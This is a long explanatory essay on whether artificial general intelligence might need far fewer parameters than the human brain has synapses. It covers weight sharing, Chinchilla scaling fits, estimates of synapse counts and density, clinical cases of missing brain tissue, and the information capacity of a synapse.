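# Could AGI need far fewer parameters than the human brain has synapses?

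## What is being compared when a model is measured against the brain?

The human brain has very roughly a hundred trillion synapses, the junctions through which one nerve cell, or neuron, influences another. The largest language models with published weights and sizes have around a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat the synapse count as a guide to the size an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need. On that view, today's largest open models are about a hundred times too small. If an artificial network can do more with each parameter than the brain does with each synapse, a model of about the present size might be enough.

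AGI here means an AI system that can do, and learn to do, the range of cognitive work that people do. Writers set the bar differently. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), a widely read forum post, uses John von Neumann, an exceptional mathematician, as its standard. A higher bar might call for a larger model, so an estimate of size is hard to interpret without knowing which bar it assumes. "Far fewer" means fewer by a factor of ten or more, which is ten trillion parameters or fewer for a brain with a hundred trillion synapses.

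### Why people pair parameters with synapses

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes on the result. A large weight gives one unit a strong influence on the next, while a weight near zero gives it almost none. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them slightly, over many examples, to reduce the error. Nearly all of a network's parameters are weights, and people use the two words interchangeably.

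A synapse does a job comparable to a parameter's. When a signal reaches it, the synapse makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire, and the strength of this effect changes with experience. According to the Davidson Institute, a science education body in Israel, Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that basic learning consists of such changes, with connections strengthening between neurons that often activate one another and weakening between neurons that do not. The designers of the first artificial networks borrowed the idea. In its *Press release* (2024) on the Nobel Prize in Physics for John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences writes that the connections in an artificial network "can be likened to synapses" and that training can make them stronger or weaker.

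Parameters and synapses can be compared because both are adjustable connection strengths, but that doesn't establish how many parameters equal one synapse. A single number may not capture a synapse's time course and chemistry, but a synapse is also noisy, so it may hold less information than a precisely stored number. The ratio matters a great deal for forecasts. According to *Parameter vs Synapse?*, another forum post, if one synapse equals one parameter, the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimates of the computing power needed for AGI would be too low by more than six orders of magnitude.

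### Connections, values, bits and operations

When someone calls the brain a hundred times larger than a model, "larger" can refer to any of four quantities. The first is the number of connections, where the output of one unit feeds into another. The second is the number of connection strengths that learning can adjust separately. The third is the amount of information stored, in bits. A 16-bit parameter can store at most 16 bits of information, though training may have stored far less in it. The fourth is the number of operations performed per second, which measures the rate of computation rather than how much the system has learned.

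A brain has about as many separate connection strengths as it has connections, because each synapse is a physical object with its own strength. In an artificial network the two numbers can differ enormously, because many connections can share one weight. In image recognition, for example, a network can slide a filter, which is a small grid of weights, across a picture. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. The sum is high wherever the picture contains the pattern that the filter detects, such as a vertical edge. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) points out that a 3×3 filter has 9 weights no matter how big the image is. Because the same weights are used at every position, a network that learns to detect a feature in one place can detect it anywhere in the image.

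If the filter visits 10,000 positions, each with its own output unit and 9 incoming connections, the layer has 90,000 connections that share 9 parameters. The table compares this layer with two others that also turn 10,000 pixels into 10,000 outputs. Its figures are based on 16 bits per parameter, ten images per second, and two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per connection, with no adjustment for the edges of the image.

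| Layer | Connections | Independent values | Storage capacity | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel feeds every output | 100 million | 100 million | 1.6 billion bits | 2 billion |
| 3×3 patches, separate weights at each position | 90,000 | 90,000 | 1.44 million bits | 1.8 million |
| 3×3 patches, one shared filter | 90,000 | 9 | 144 bits | 1.8 million |

Sharing weights reduces the number of values, and with it the storage capacity, without changing the connections or the operations.

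The table also separates two savings, one from local connectivity, which restricts each unit to a small patch, and one from sharing weights across positions. *Learning in the Machine* (2019) cautions that local connectivity cuts the parameter count in networks of this type at least as much as weight sharing does, but the split depends on the sizes involved. In the table, locality saves a factor of about 1,100 and sharing saves a further factor of 10,000. The brain's synapse count already includes the benefit of sparse wiring, because a neuron in the cortex connects to thousands of other cells rather than billions. But the brain has no known mechanism for weight sharing, which would require copying the strength of one synapse to thousands of others.

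Real networks show the same gap on a smaller scale. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues trained a network to read digits from handwritten zip codes. It had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters, or about 38 connections per parameter. In its first layer, 576 units at different places on the image all used the same 26 weights. The researchers reasoned that a detector useful on one part of an image is probably useful elsewhere, and that a fully connected network would have had too many free parameters to generalize to new digits. The sharing worked because the task had that regularity, but it also meant that these units could not learn to detect different features at different positions, as units with separate weights could.

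The brain's operations per second are a different quantity from its number of synapses, although estimates of the two can coincide. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* puts the brain's activity at 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second, and the upper figure equals the usual count of synapses. Spread over 10^14 synapses, that activity comes to one signal per synapse every one to ten seconds. A language model with a trillion parameters, all in use, performs about two operations per parameter for each piece of text it produces. At 50 pieces a second, it would also reach 10^14 operations per second, with a hundredth as many connections. One commenter on the post objected that the brain's operations are sparse, while a graphics processor reaches its advertised speed only on dense blocks of arithmetic. That objection matters for what hardware an AGI would run on, but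 not for how many parameters it would have.

### Tokens, loss and mixture-of-experts models

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, it sees a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training loss measures how poor these predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Technical papers such as *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024) call this "per-token cross-entropy". With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero.

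Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where each operation is one addition or multiplication. FLOP per second is a measure of speed. A common approximation of the total is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of that year's report.

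The approximation assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing component that picks a few of them for each token. Such a model might have a trillion parameters in total but use only 30 billion on any one token. Developers had built models of this kind with more than a trillion parameters by 2021. The total is the right number to compare with the synapse count, because every expert stores something learned in training and because most of the brain's synapses are also inactive at any given moment. The number of parameters used per token is the right one for comparing operations.

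### The scaling law

The best-known formula connecting size with performance comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final loss L with

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model removes. Text is partly unpredictable, and even an ideal predictor would sometimes be surprised. A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the penalty for having trained on a finite amount of text. A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the results.

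The constants first published were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their conclusions, the unrounded constants give a size penalty of about 0.081 and a data penalty of about 0.075, for a total loss of about 1.97.

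By the same formula, more data can make up for fewer parameters only up to a point. A model half as large as Chinchilla would need about 2.6 times as much text to reach the same loss. A model one tenth as large could never reach it, because its size penalty alone (0.18) exceeds Chinchilla's two penalties together. But the constants describe one family of networks trained on one kind of text. Any gain from a better way of reusing weights would appear as a smaller A or a larger a, and the formula cannot be used to predict whether such a gain is possible. Nobody has measured A or a for brain tissue either, so putting 10^14 in place of N gives no information about a brain.

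The formula is also least reliable where this question needs it most, so extrapolating it from 16 billion parameters to a hundred trillion deserves very little trust. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that it errs by several percent when model size and data are far out of balance, as they would be for a small model trained on an enormous amount of text. The paper attributes the error to adding the two penalties, which treats size and data as if they did not interact. Raising the sum to a fitted power cut the error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that fits to small training runs predict large ones poorly, and worse as the gap in computation widens. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) found alternative fits to four published sets of training runs that matched the data at least as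 well as the standard fit. When the fits were extended to 300 times the largest training computation, their estimates of the computation needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

### The argument and its premises

The case for a small AGI, in the form that appeals to reuse, runs as follows.

1. The human brain has about 10^14 synapses.
2. Artificial networks reuse the same weights for many concepts and many steps of computation.
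3. Reuse lowers the number of parameters that a given ability requires.
4. Therefore AGI could need far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses.

The synapse count in premise 1 is rough, but the more serious dispute is over how many of those synapses cognition needs. If a tenth of them would be enough, the brain sets a lower standard for models than its total synapse count suggests.

Nobody disputes premise 2 as a description of artificial networks, but the argument also needs these networks to reuse weights in ways that brains do not. A synapse can take part in many memories, and signals pass through the same synapses repeatedly over a lifetime. *Learning in the Machine* distinguishes sharing across space, as in the filter, from sharing over time, which occurs when a network feeds its output back into itself. The brain is full of feedback loops, so it has plenty of sharing over time.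 Reuse that occurs in both systems cannot explain why one of them should be smaller. The clearest advantage that only the artificial network has is copying weights across positions.

Premise 3 is the most contested. The filter shows that reuse can reduce the number of parameters by a factor of 10,000 when a task repeats at every position. But much of what people know does not repeat in this way. Knowing the capital of Peru does not help a network work out the melting point of tin, so it must store both facts. The size of the reduction therefore depends on how much of general intelligence is repeated procedure and how much is separate facts.

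The conclusion could be true even if premise 3 is weak. Synapses might each hold only a little information, or the brain might have many spare ones because a person has to learn from so little data. The algorithm that trains artificial networks might make better use of each connection than the brain's learning does, a possibility Hinton has raised in comparing what GPT-4 knows with what a person knows. A small model could also compute for longer, or look facts up instead of storing them. An AGI with a trillion parameters would therefore prove the conclusion right without showing that reuse was the reason.

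## How many synapses does the human brain have, and are all of them needed?

Nobody has counted the synapses in a human brain. Complete wiring maps exist only for small nervous systems, such as those of the roundworm *C. elegans* (302 neurons) and the fruit fly (100,000 to 130,000 neurons). *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) estimates that imaging a whole human brain with the method used on the fly would take 17 million years. Every human total is therefore an extrapolation. Some researchers multiply the number of neurons by the average number of synapses on each. Others measure the density of synapses in a small piece of tissue and multiply by the volume of the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which is largely responsible for perception, language and reasoning.

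### Neurons times synapses per neuron

The neuron count is the firmer of the two factors. Many textbooks give 100 billion, but Azevedo and colleagues reported about 86 billion in 2009. They dissolved brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, marked the nuclei that came from neurons and counted samples of the liquid, which avoids the problem that neurons are packed much more tightly in some places than in others. About 69 billion of the neurons were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The cortex had about 16 billion and the rest of the brain less than one billion. (Nowinski gives 12.4 billion for the cortex from the same study, but the parts would then fall four billion short of the whole.)

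The number of synapses per neuron is much less certain. Nowinski treats 1,000, 10,000 and 30,000 as plausible averages and uses totals of 30 to 138 billion neurons. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 30 trillion synapses, and the highest give about 4,000 trillion.

An average number of synapses per neuron is a poor guide because neurons differ so much. Most neurons in the brain are granule cells of the cerebellum, which have only a handful of synapses each, while a Purkinje cell, also in the cerebellum, can have up to 200,000, according to AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain*. The pyramidal cells that make up most of the cortex have roughly 1,000 to 10,000, by the estimates collected in *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022). Assuming 10,000 for every neuron in the brain gives the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons 690 trillion synapses. If nearly all of those neurons are granule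 cells receiving about five synapses each, the granule cells receive only around 0.35 trillion in total. The much rarer Purkinje cells add to that, but 690 trillion is still far too high.

Multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron works better for the cortex alone. AI Impacts quotes a 2005 article by Drachman that puts the cortex at 20 billion neurons with an average of 7,000 synapses each, or 140 trillion synapses. With 16 billion neurons, the total would be 112 trillion.

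Nowinski argues that any such product must be halved, because a synapse joins two neurons and so gets counted twice. This is correct if "synapses per neuron" includes both the synapses where a neuron receives signals and the ones where it sends them, since each synapse is then counted once for the sender and once for the receiver. If the figure includes only the synapses where a neuron receives signals, or comes from dividing all the synapses in a block of tissue by the number of neurons in it, each synapse is counted once and halving gives half the correct total.

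Multiplying the per-neuron averages Nowinski cites by the number of neurons appears to give the total number of synapses, with no need to halve the result. For example, DeFelipe examined a column of cortex with 158 neurons and 4,483,400 synapses, or more than 28,000 per neuron. Halving the product of that average and the number of neurons would miss 2.24 million synapses. Nowinski also equates a textbook total of 10^14 synapses with 1,000 per neuron, which is right for 100 billion neurons only if the product isn't halved. In any case, a factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty in the average.

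### Synapse density times cortical volume

Measuring synapse density avoids having to estimate how many synapses an average neuron has. A microscopist cuts preserved tissue into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, or shaves a block down layer by layer, and photographs each surface with an electron microscope. The stacked images show individual synapses in three dimensions, and dividing their number by the volume of tissue gives the density.

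The cortex is about 2.5 millimetres thick and would cover about 2,000 square centimetres if flattened, so its volume is roughly 500,000 cubic millimetres. AI Impacts quotes a volume twice as large, but that measurement includes the white matter beneath the cortex, which is mostly long-distance fibres and has very few synapses.

*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest human sample. Surgeons had removed the tissue from the temporal lobe of a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. The sample had a volume of 1.05 cubic millimetres and contained about 57,000 cells, including 16,087 neurons. Software detected 149.9 million synapses in it.

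Plaza-Alonso, Cano-Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics in the human entorhinal cortex*, imaged 63 tiny blocks of tissue instead of one large sample. The blocks were taken at autopsy from three people's brains, all from the entorhinal cortex, which passes information between the rest of the cortex and the hippocampus, a structure that memory depends on. Together they had less than a thirty-thousandth of the volume of the epilepsy sample, but the researchers identified each synapse individually and found a density of 410 million per cubic millimetre. A comparable figure for area 21, in the temporal lobe, is 490 million.

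The highest density in the table, 660 million, is an assumption. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues, 2024) takes the value from an earlier microscopy study and applies it to every region in a computer simulation of one hemisphere.

| Origin of the density | Synapses per cubic millimetre | Implied total for the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal lobe, surgical sample | 150 million | 75 trillion |
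| Entorhinal cortex, autopsy samples | 410 million | 205 trillion |
| Area 21, temporal lobe | 490 million | 245 trillion |
| Value assumed for a model of the cortex | 660 million | 330 trillion |

Regional differences explain less of this spread than one might expect. The surgical sample came from the middle temporal gyrus, the fold of the brain that contains area 21, yet the two densities differ by more than a factor of three.

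Some of the gap comes from what each group included in the volume it measured. Plaza-Alonso and colleagues measured only neuropil, the tangle of fine branches between the cell bodies and blood vessels. Neuropil makes up 86 to 96 percent of the grey matter in that region, depending on the layer, so correcting for the rest lowers the 205 trillion estimate to between 176 and 197 trillion. The surgical sample included cell bodies, blood vessels and some white matter, which all lower its synapse density.

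Tissue also shrinks during preparation, which makes synapses look more densely packed than they were in life unless researchers correct for it. In *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide* (Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues, 2020), mouse tissue shrank to 86 percent of its original volume, which inflates the uncorrected density by 16 percent.

The detection method may matter more. When Shapson-Coe and colleagues checked their software's results by hand, they found that it had missed 11 percent of excitatory synapses, which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and 35 percent of inhibitory ones, which make it less likely, and had reported some synapses that did not exist. Correcting for all these errors raised the total only from 149.9 million to 152.8 million, so the errors they measured cannot explain a threefold gap. The two studies also disagree about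 the share of synapses that are inhibitory, which was a third in the surgical sample by the corrected count and 6 percent in the entorhinal samples. Per cubic millimetre, the software found about a quarter as many excitatory synapses as the entorhinal study did and more than twice as many inhibitory ones. Regional variation could explain some of these differences, but the two methods probably count somewhat different things as synapses.

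The surgical sample also had only about 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, a third fewer than earlier estimates for the human temporal cortex. At that density the whole cortex would contain eight billion neurons, half the number that Azevedo and colleagues found. Counting synapses per neuron partly avoids this problem, because swollen tissue or a strip of white matter lowers the density of both. The sample had about 9,500 synapses per neuron. For 16 billion neurons, that makes 152 trillion synapses in the cortex, which is twice the estimate based on the sample's synapse density and close to the 150 trillion that Pakkenberg and colleagues estimated from microscope sections in 1997 and 2003. I would not read much precision into the agreement, but a cortical total between 100 and 250 trillion fits most of the evidence.

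### The rest of the brain, and where a quadrillion comes from

There is little human data on synapse counts outside the cortex, so AI Impacts estimates the whole-brain total using two rough proxies, volume and energy use. The neocortex, which is nearly all of the human cortex, takes up about 80 percent of the brain's volume and uses about 44 percent of its energy. If synapses are distributed like volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the cortex. If they are distributed like energy use, it has about 2.3 times as many. With 140 trillion synapses in the cortex, the whole brain would have 180 to 320 trillion. Neither proxy is very good, since the 80 percent includes white matter and neurons don't use energy only for synapses.

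Evidence from mice favours the lower end. Santuy and colleagues used fluorescent markers to label two proteins found at excitatory synapses, and estimated minimum densities in more than a hundred brain regions. The cortex and hippocampus had some of the highest densities, and the cerebellum and brainstem some of the lowest. But the estimates all rely on a conversion factor measured in one part of the hippocampus, and the human brain may not follow the mouse pattern. Mouse densities certainly do not carry over directly to humans. *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* puts mouse cortex at about a billion synapses per cubic millimetre. At that density, a human cortex would have 500 trillion.

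Some sources give much larger totals, up to 10^15 (a quadrillion). AI Impacts traced several of these and found little support for them. One website gave 10^14 to 10^15 with no source. In 2015, Wikipedia gave 10^15 for a three-year-old child, before the brain loses many of its synapses, and 100 to 500 trillion for an adult. The same article multiplied 7,000 synapses by all 100 billion neurons to get 700 trillion, although Drachman had given that average only for the 20 billion neurons in the neocortex. Multiplying 100 billion neurons by 10,000 synapses each gives a quadrillion, but this assumes that granule cells have as many synapses as large cortical neurons.

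The upper figure has influenced forecasts of AI. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates the brain's computation in several ways. One method multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 signals per synapse per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. In his post *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes considers the top of that range overly conservative and lowers it to 10^14. A commenter who disagrees with much of the post accepts 10^14 as the better middle estimate.

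Byrnes's figure is a rate, so it could reflect fewer synapses, less frequent signals or both. The case against a quadrillion synapses is strong even without it. Fitting that many in the cortex would require two billion per cubic millimetre, three times the highest density in the table, and the cerebellum's granule cells have far too few synapses to make up the difference. Carlsmith was estimating how much computation would be enough, so overestimating the number of synapses matters less there than in a comparison with a model's parameter count.

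A reasonable range for that comparison is 100 to 300 trillion synapses. A trillion-parameter model has 100 to 300 times fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. The threshold for "far fewer", a tenth of the synapse count, is 10 to 30 trillion parameters.

### How many of them does thinking need?

Many of the brain's synapses do work an AGI might not need, such as keeping a body upright or controlling breathing. Some of the rest may be duplicates. Shapson-Coe and colleagues traced by hand the outgoing fibre of one cortical neuron, which reached 397 other cells. It made one synapse with 72 percent of them, two with 16 percent and as many as 53 with one cell, an average of roughly 1.6 per cell. If all the synapses between two cells acted as one connection strength, the brain would have perhaps a third fewer independent strengths than synapses. However, the researchers picked this neuron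 because of its unusually strong connection to one cell, and synapses on different branches of a cell can have different effects.

Counting only the language areas reduces the number more. Byrnes takes them to be about a tenth of the cortex, which would mean 10 to 25 trillion synapses. A commenter on his post argues that it is fair to compare a language model such as GPT-3 with these areas, since both process language. The commenter adds that enlarging the language areas alone would not produce general intelligence, so a tenth of the cortex is not an estimate of what AGI needs.

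People with missing brain tissue provide more direct evidence. The cerebellum has about 80 percent of the brain's neurons, and a very few people are born without one. In 2015 Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China who had no cerebellum. She did not walk unaided until she was seven, and she still had an unsteady gait and slurred speech, but she understood language and her mental impairment was mild. Most of the brain's neurons are evidently not essential for ordinary thought. The case is much weaker evidence about synapses, because most cerebellar neurons are granule cells, which have few synapses each, and her cortex was intact.

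Removing a cerebral hemisphere is a better test, since it takes away close to half of the cortex and its synapses. Surgeons do this, or disconnect the hemisphere, in some children with severe epilepsy. In 2019, Kliemann and colleagues studied six adults who had done well after having the operation in childhood. Their language was intact, and scans showed that their brain networks were organised much as usual. In a 2004 study of 71 children, Pulsifer and colleagues found that test scores usually changed little after surgery, but many of the children had scored far below average before it and remained there.

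The hemisphere that the surgeons removed was diseased and may already have been contributing little, so the stable scores don't show that half the cortex is spare. Young brains can also move functions such as language to the other hemisphere, and outcomes are worse in adults. At best, these patients show that a person can reason and hold a conversation with about half the usual number of synapses. Half is still 50 to 150 trillion, at least 50 times the number of parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

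Brain weight also varies among healthy adults, from 1,100 to 1,800 grams, and people with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and test scores, so size accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in scores, assuming a linear relationship. Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, goes a little too far in concluding that the differences in size do not appear to matter. He bases this on the observation that people with brains of very different sizes seem to have similar abilities. A weak correlation would be likely if most synapses were spare, but equally likely if people with the same number of synapses differed in how well those synapses were organised. Volume is also only a rough proxy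 for synapse count. And since the heaviest of these brains weighs less than twice as much as the lightest, the correlation can't show what would happen to a person with a tenth of the usual number of synapses.

*Homo floresiensis*, an extinct relative of modern humans that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres, a third the size of a modern human's. It made sophisticated tools and may have travelled by sea. However, we can't test its reasoning, and we can infer little about its language or mathematical ability from its tools.

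Comparisons between living species show that brain size is only weakly related to ability. Mahon notes that gorillas and oxen both have brains of about 500 grams and behave very differently, while a sperm whale's brain weighs up to 9,200 grams, almost seven times as much as a person's. Crows and their relatives have brains of only 6 to 15 grams, around a hundredth of the human weight, yet some of them make tools, such as hooks bent from wire, and solve problems that most mammals cannot. This is partly because birds pack neurons much more tightly than mammals do, so a crow has more neurons than its brain weight suggests. A crow's abilities are still narrow by the standard of AGI, since no known animal with a brain of that size can learn chemistry from a book.

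## How much information do the brain's synapses hold?

The number of synapses in a brain limits its storage capacity, which is the most information it could hold. The information a person has actually learned and kept may be far less. This stored information matters more for the size of an AGI, because an artificial system that had learned the same things would need room only for what the person had stored. Neuroscientists can estimate the capacity of single synapses from their anatomy. Nobody has a comparable way to measure what a whole brain has stored, so estimates of that rely on memory tests and comparisons with language models.

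### Bits per synapse

A synapse's capacity depends on how many different strengths it can reliably take. A synapse with n strengths, all used equally often, can store log2 n bits, or one bit for two strengths and two bits for four.

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex and hippocampus sit on spines, tiny knobs on the branches (dendrites) where a neuron receives signals. Stronger synapses have larger spine heads, so researchers use the volume of the head as a stand-in for strength. It is harder to find out how precisely the brain sets that volume. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used a natural experiment that occurs when one axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have received the same signals, and the same cell has responded. If experience sets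 a synapse's strength, the two should end up equally strong, and any difference between them measures the imprecision of the process.

The researchers reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus about six micrometres across and measured 287 complete spines in it. Together with tissue from two other rats, this gave them 17 usable pairs of synapses in which the same axon met the same dendrite twice. Within a typical pair, the standard deviation of the spine head volumes was 8.3 percent of their mean, and small synapses matched as closely as large ones. Synapses that one axon made on different dendrites were no more alike than synapses picked at random. The match therefore seems to come from the shared history of both cells, rather than from each axon tending to make synapses of one size.

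To turn this precision into bits, the researchers calculated how many distinguishable sizes would fit into the range they had observed, in which the largest head was 60 times the volume of the smallest. They spaced the sizes so that an observer could tell two neighbouring ones apart 69 percent of the time, a common threshold in perception research. The number of sizes is then

N = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

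where 1.015 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the threshold. Since log2 26 is 4.7, a synapse could store about 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76 percent gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the choice of threshold hardly matters.

The same group later reanalyzed the same tissue with a different method in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024). They sorted the spine heads into non-overlapping size bins and found 24 distinguishable sizes, with a standard error of more than five. A synapse could store 4.59 bits if all 24 sizes were equally common, and 4.1 bits at the frequencies they observed.

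The agreement with the 2015 figure is weaker support than it seems. Samavat and colleagues report 12 percent variation within pairs, compared with 8.3 percent in 2015. The two values differ by a factor of about the square root of two, as do the two standard formulas for the standard deviation of a sample of two, so the measurements themselves may not have changed. With 12 percent, the 2015 calculation gives only 19 sizes, or 4.2 bits. The later analysis still finds 24 sizes partly because it includes every complete spine in the block, which widens the range of volumes from 60-fold to 163-fold.

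Other parts of the brain seem to have less precise synapses. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues found only five distinguishable synapse sizes, or about 2 bits per synapse, in the dentate gyrus, another part of the rat hippocampus (*Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus*, 2022). After electrical stimulation that strengthens synapses, they found ten sizes, or about 3 bits. For the cortex of several mammals, *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (2023) gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine and 1 to 1.5 trillion bits per cubic centimetre. At that density, a human cortex of 500 cubic centimetres could hold about 60 to 95 terabytes.

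*Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (2022) suggests an even lower figure for mouse visual cortex. It describes synapse size as the sum of two parts, one that is either large or small and one that varies continuously. When two synapses joined the same pair of cells, their large-or-small parts tended to match, but their continuous parts were unrelated. By Bartol and colleagues' reasoning, only the shared part can record the synapses' common history, and it holds about one bit. The figure of 4.7 bits, which comes from an unusually precise region of the rat hippocampus, is therefore probably a high estimate for the whole brain.

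### What a network can retrieve

An anatomist can measure the size of each synapse with a microscope, but a brain has to recover the stored information through the firing of neurons. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (2014) distinguishes between the information available in these two ways, and the difference can be large.

The physicist Elizabeth Gardner found the best-known limit on retrieval in 1988. She considered a unit with N incoming connections that must learn a list of input patterns, each paired with the answer "on" or "off". If the patterns and answers are random, one set of weights can reproduce at most about 2N answers without error. Each answer is one bit, so the unit stores at most about 2 bits per connection.

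Gardner's limit assumes that the weights can take any value, positive or negative, and that the unit has the best possible weights, whether or not any learning rule could find them. So even unlimited precision yields only 2 bits per weight. Krauth and Mézard showed a year later that weights with only two possible values can still store about 0.83 bits each, so most of a weight's precision doesn't help store random answers. The learning rule can reduce storage more than low precision does. The simple version of Hebb's rule in Hopfield's 1982 network stores only about 0.14 bits per connection before recall breaks down.

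Random patterns are the hardest to learn because they have no regularities to exploit. A unit that learns a rule can give far more than 2N correct answers, but those answers follow from the rule, so they don't amount to more than 2 bits of learned information per connection.

A brain also has to keep learning for decades, and synapses with a limited range of strengths overwrite old memories as they store new ones. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated how much this reduces storage. Synapses with a few discrete strengths stored about as much information as synapses with continuous, unlimited strengths, as long as the number of synapses per neuron was below a critical value comparable to the numbers in real brains.

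Multiplying bits per synapse by the number of synapses also assumes that each synapse stores something different. According to *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026), no general framework existed for measuring the information in a network's connections. The preprint proposes one for networks that learn by Hebb's rule, and calculates how much information single connections, pairs and larger groups carry about the stored patterns. Until someone can apply such a method to brain tissue, a total for the whole brain is only an upper limit on capacity.

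### Is a synapse worth more or less than a parameter?

One reason to count a synapse as more than one parameter is that neurons do more than add up their inputs. In 2021 Beniaguev, Segev and London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a neuron from the rat cortex, predicting its output to the millisecond from the signals arriving at its synapses. They needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate it well. When they removed NMDA receptors, which let nearby synapses reinforce one another, from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough. Human neurons may be more complex still. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, reports that networks of every depth tested imitated a human neuron less accurately than a comparable rat one.

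The number of parameters needed to imitate a neuron depends heavily on the type of network used. The first network had millions of parameters, while the simulated neuron had only about 1,300 synapses. In 2023, Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated neuron with fewer than 10,000 parameters, or under eight per synapse, by using a unit with slowly fading memory and dendrite-like branches. The first result therefore doesn't show that the brain is equivalent to a network with thousands of times more parameters than the brain has synapses.

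Many of those parameters also describe how this type of neuron works, which doesn't depend on what the animal has learned. An engineer could write that description once and reuse it for every neuron of the type. The experiment is good evidence that a neuron computes more than an artificial unit, which affects estimates of the brain's operations per second. It is much weaker evidence that a synapse stores more than a parameter.

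The location of a synapse is a better reason to count it as more than one parameter. Brains grow new synapses and lose old ones, so learning can change which neurons connect as well as how strongly. If a new synapse could have formed at any of ten places, its location can hold up to log2 10, or 3.3 bits, in addition to the information in its strength. In a layer where every unit connects to every other, the wiring holds no information because every possible connection is already present.

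A full record of the brain's wiring would be far larger, but most of it would not be learned information. Nowinski calculates that recording which two neurons a synapse joins, and at which of their endings, takes 9 to 14 bytes, and that a complete list for the brain could take up to 29 petabytes (29,000 terabytes). Most of each entry is used to identify one neuron among tens of billions. But an axon passes close to only a tiny fraction of those neurons, and genes and chance also influence which ones it connects to.

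But synapses are unreliable, and many fail to release any chemical signal when an impulse arrives. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many impulses it would take to average out this randomness to the 8.3 percent precision they had measured. A synapse that responds to half of the impulses needs about 145, and one that responds to a tenth needs about 1,300, which would take 22 minutes at one impulse per second. They suggest that slow chemical processes in the spine do this averaging when they set the spine's size. Still, no single impulse can convey the synapse's strength that precisely, while a chip reads a stored weight exactly every time. A neuron averages out some of the noise by adding up thousands of synapses, so the precision isn't wasted, but the brain needs extra synapses to make use of it.

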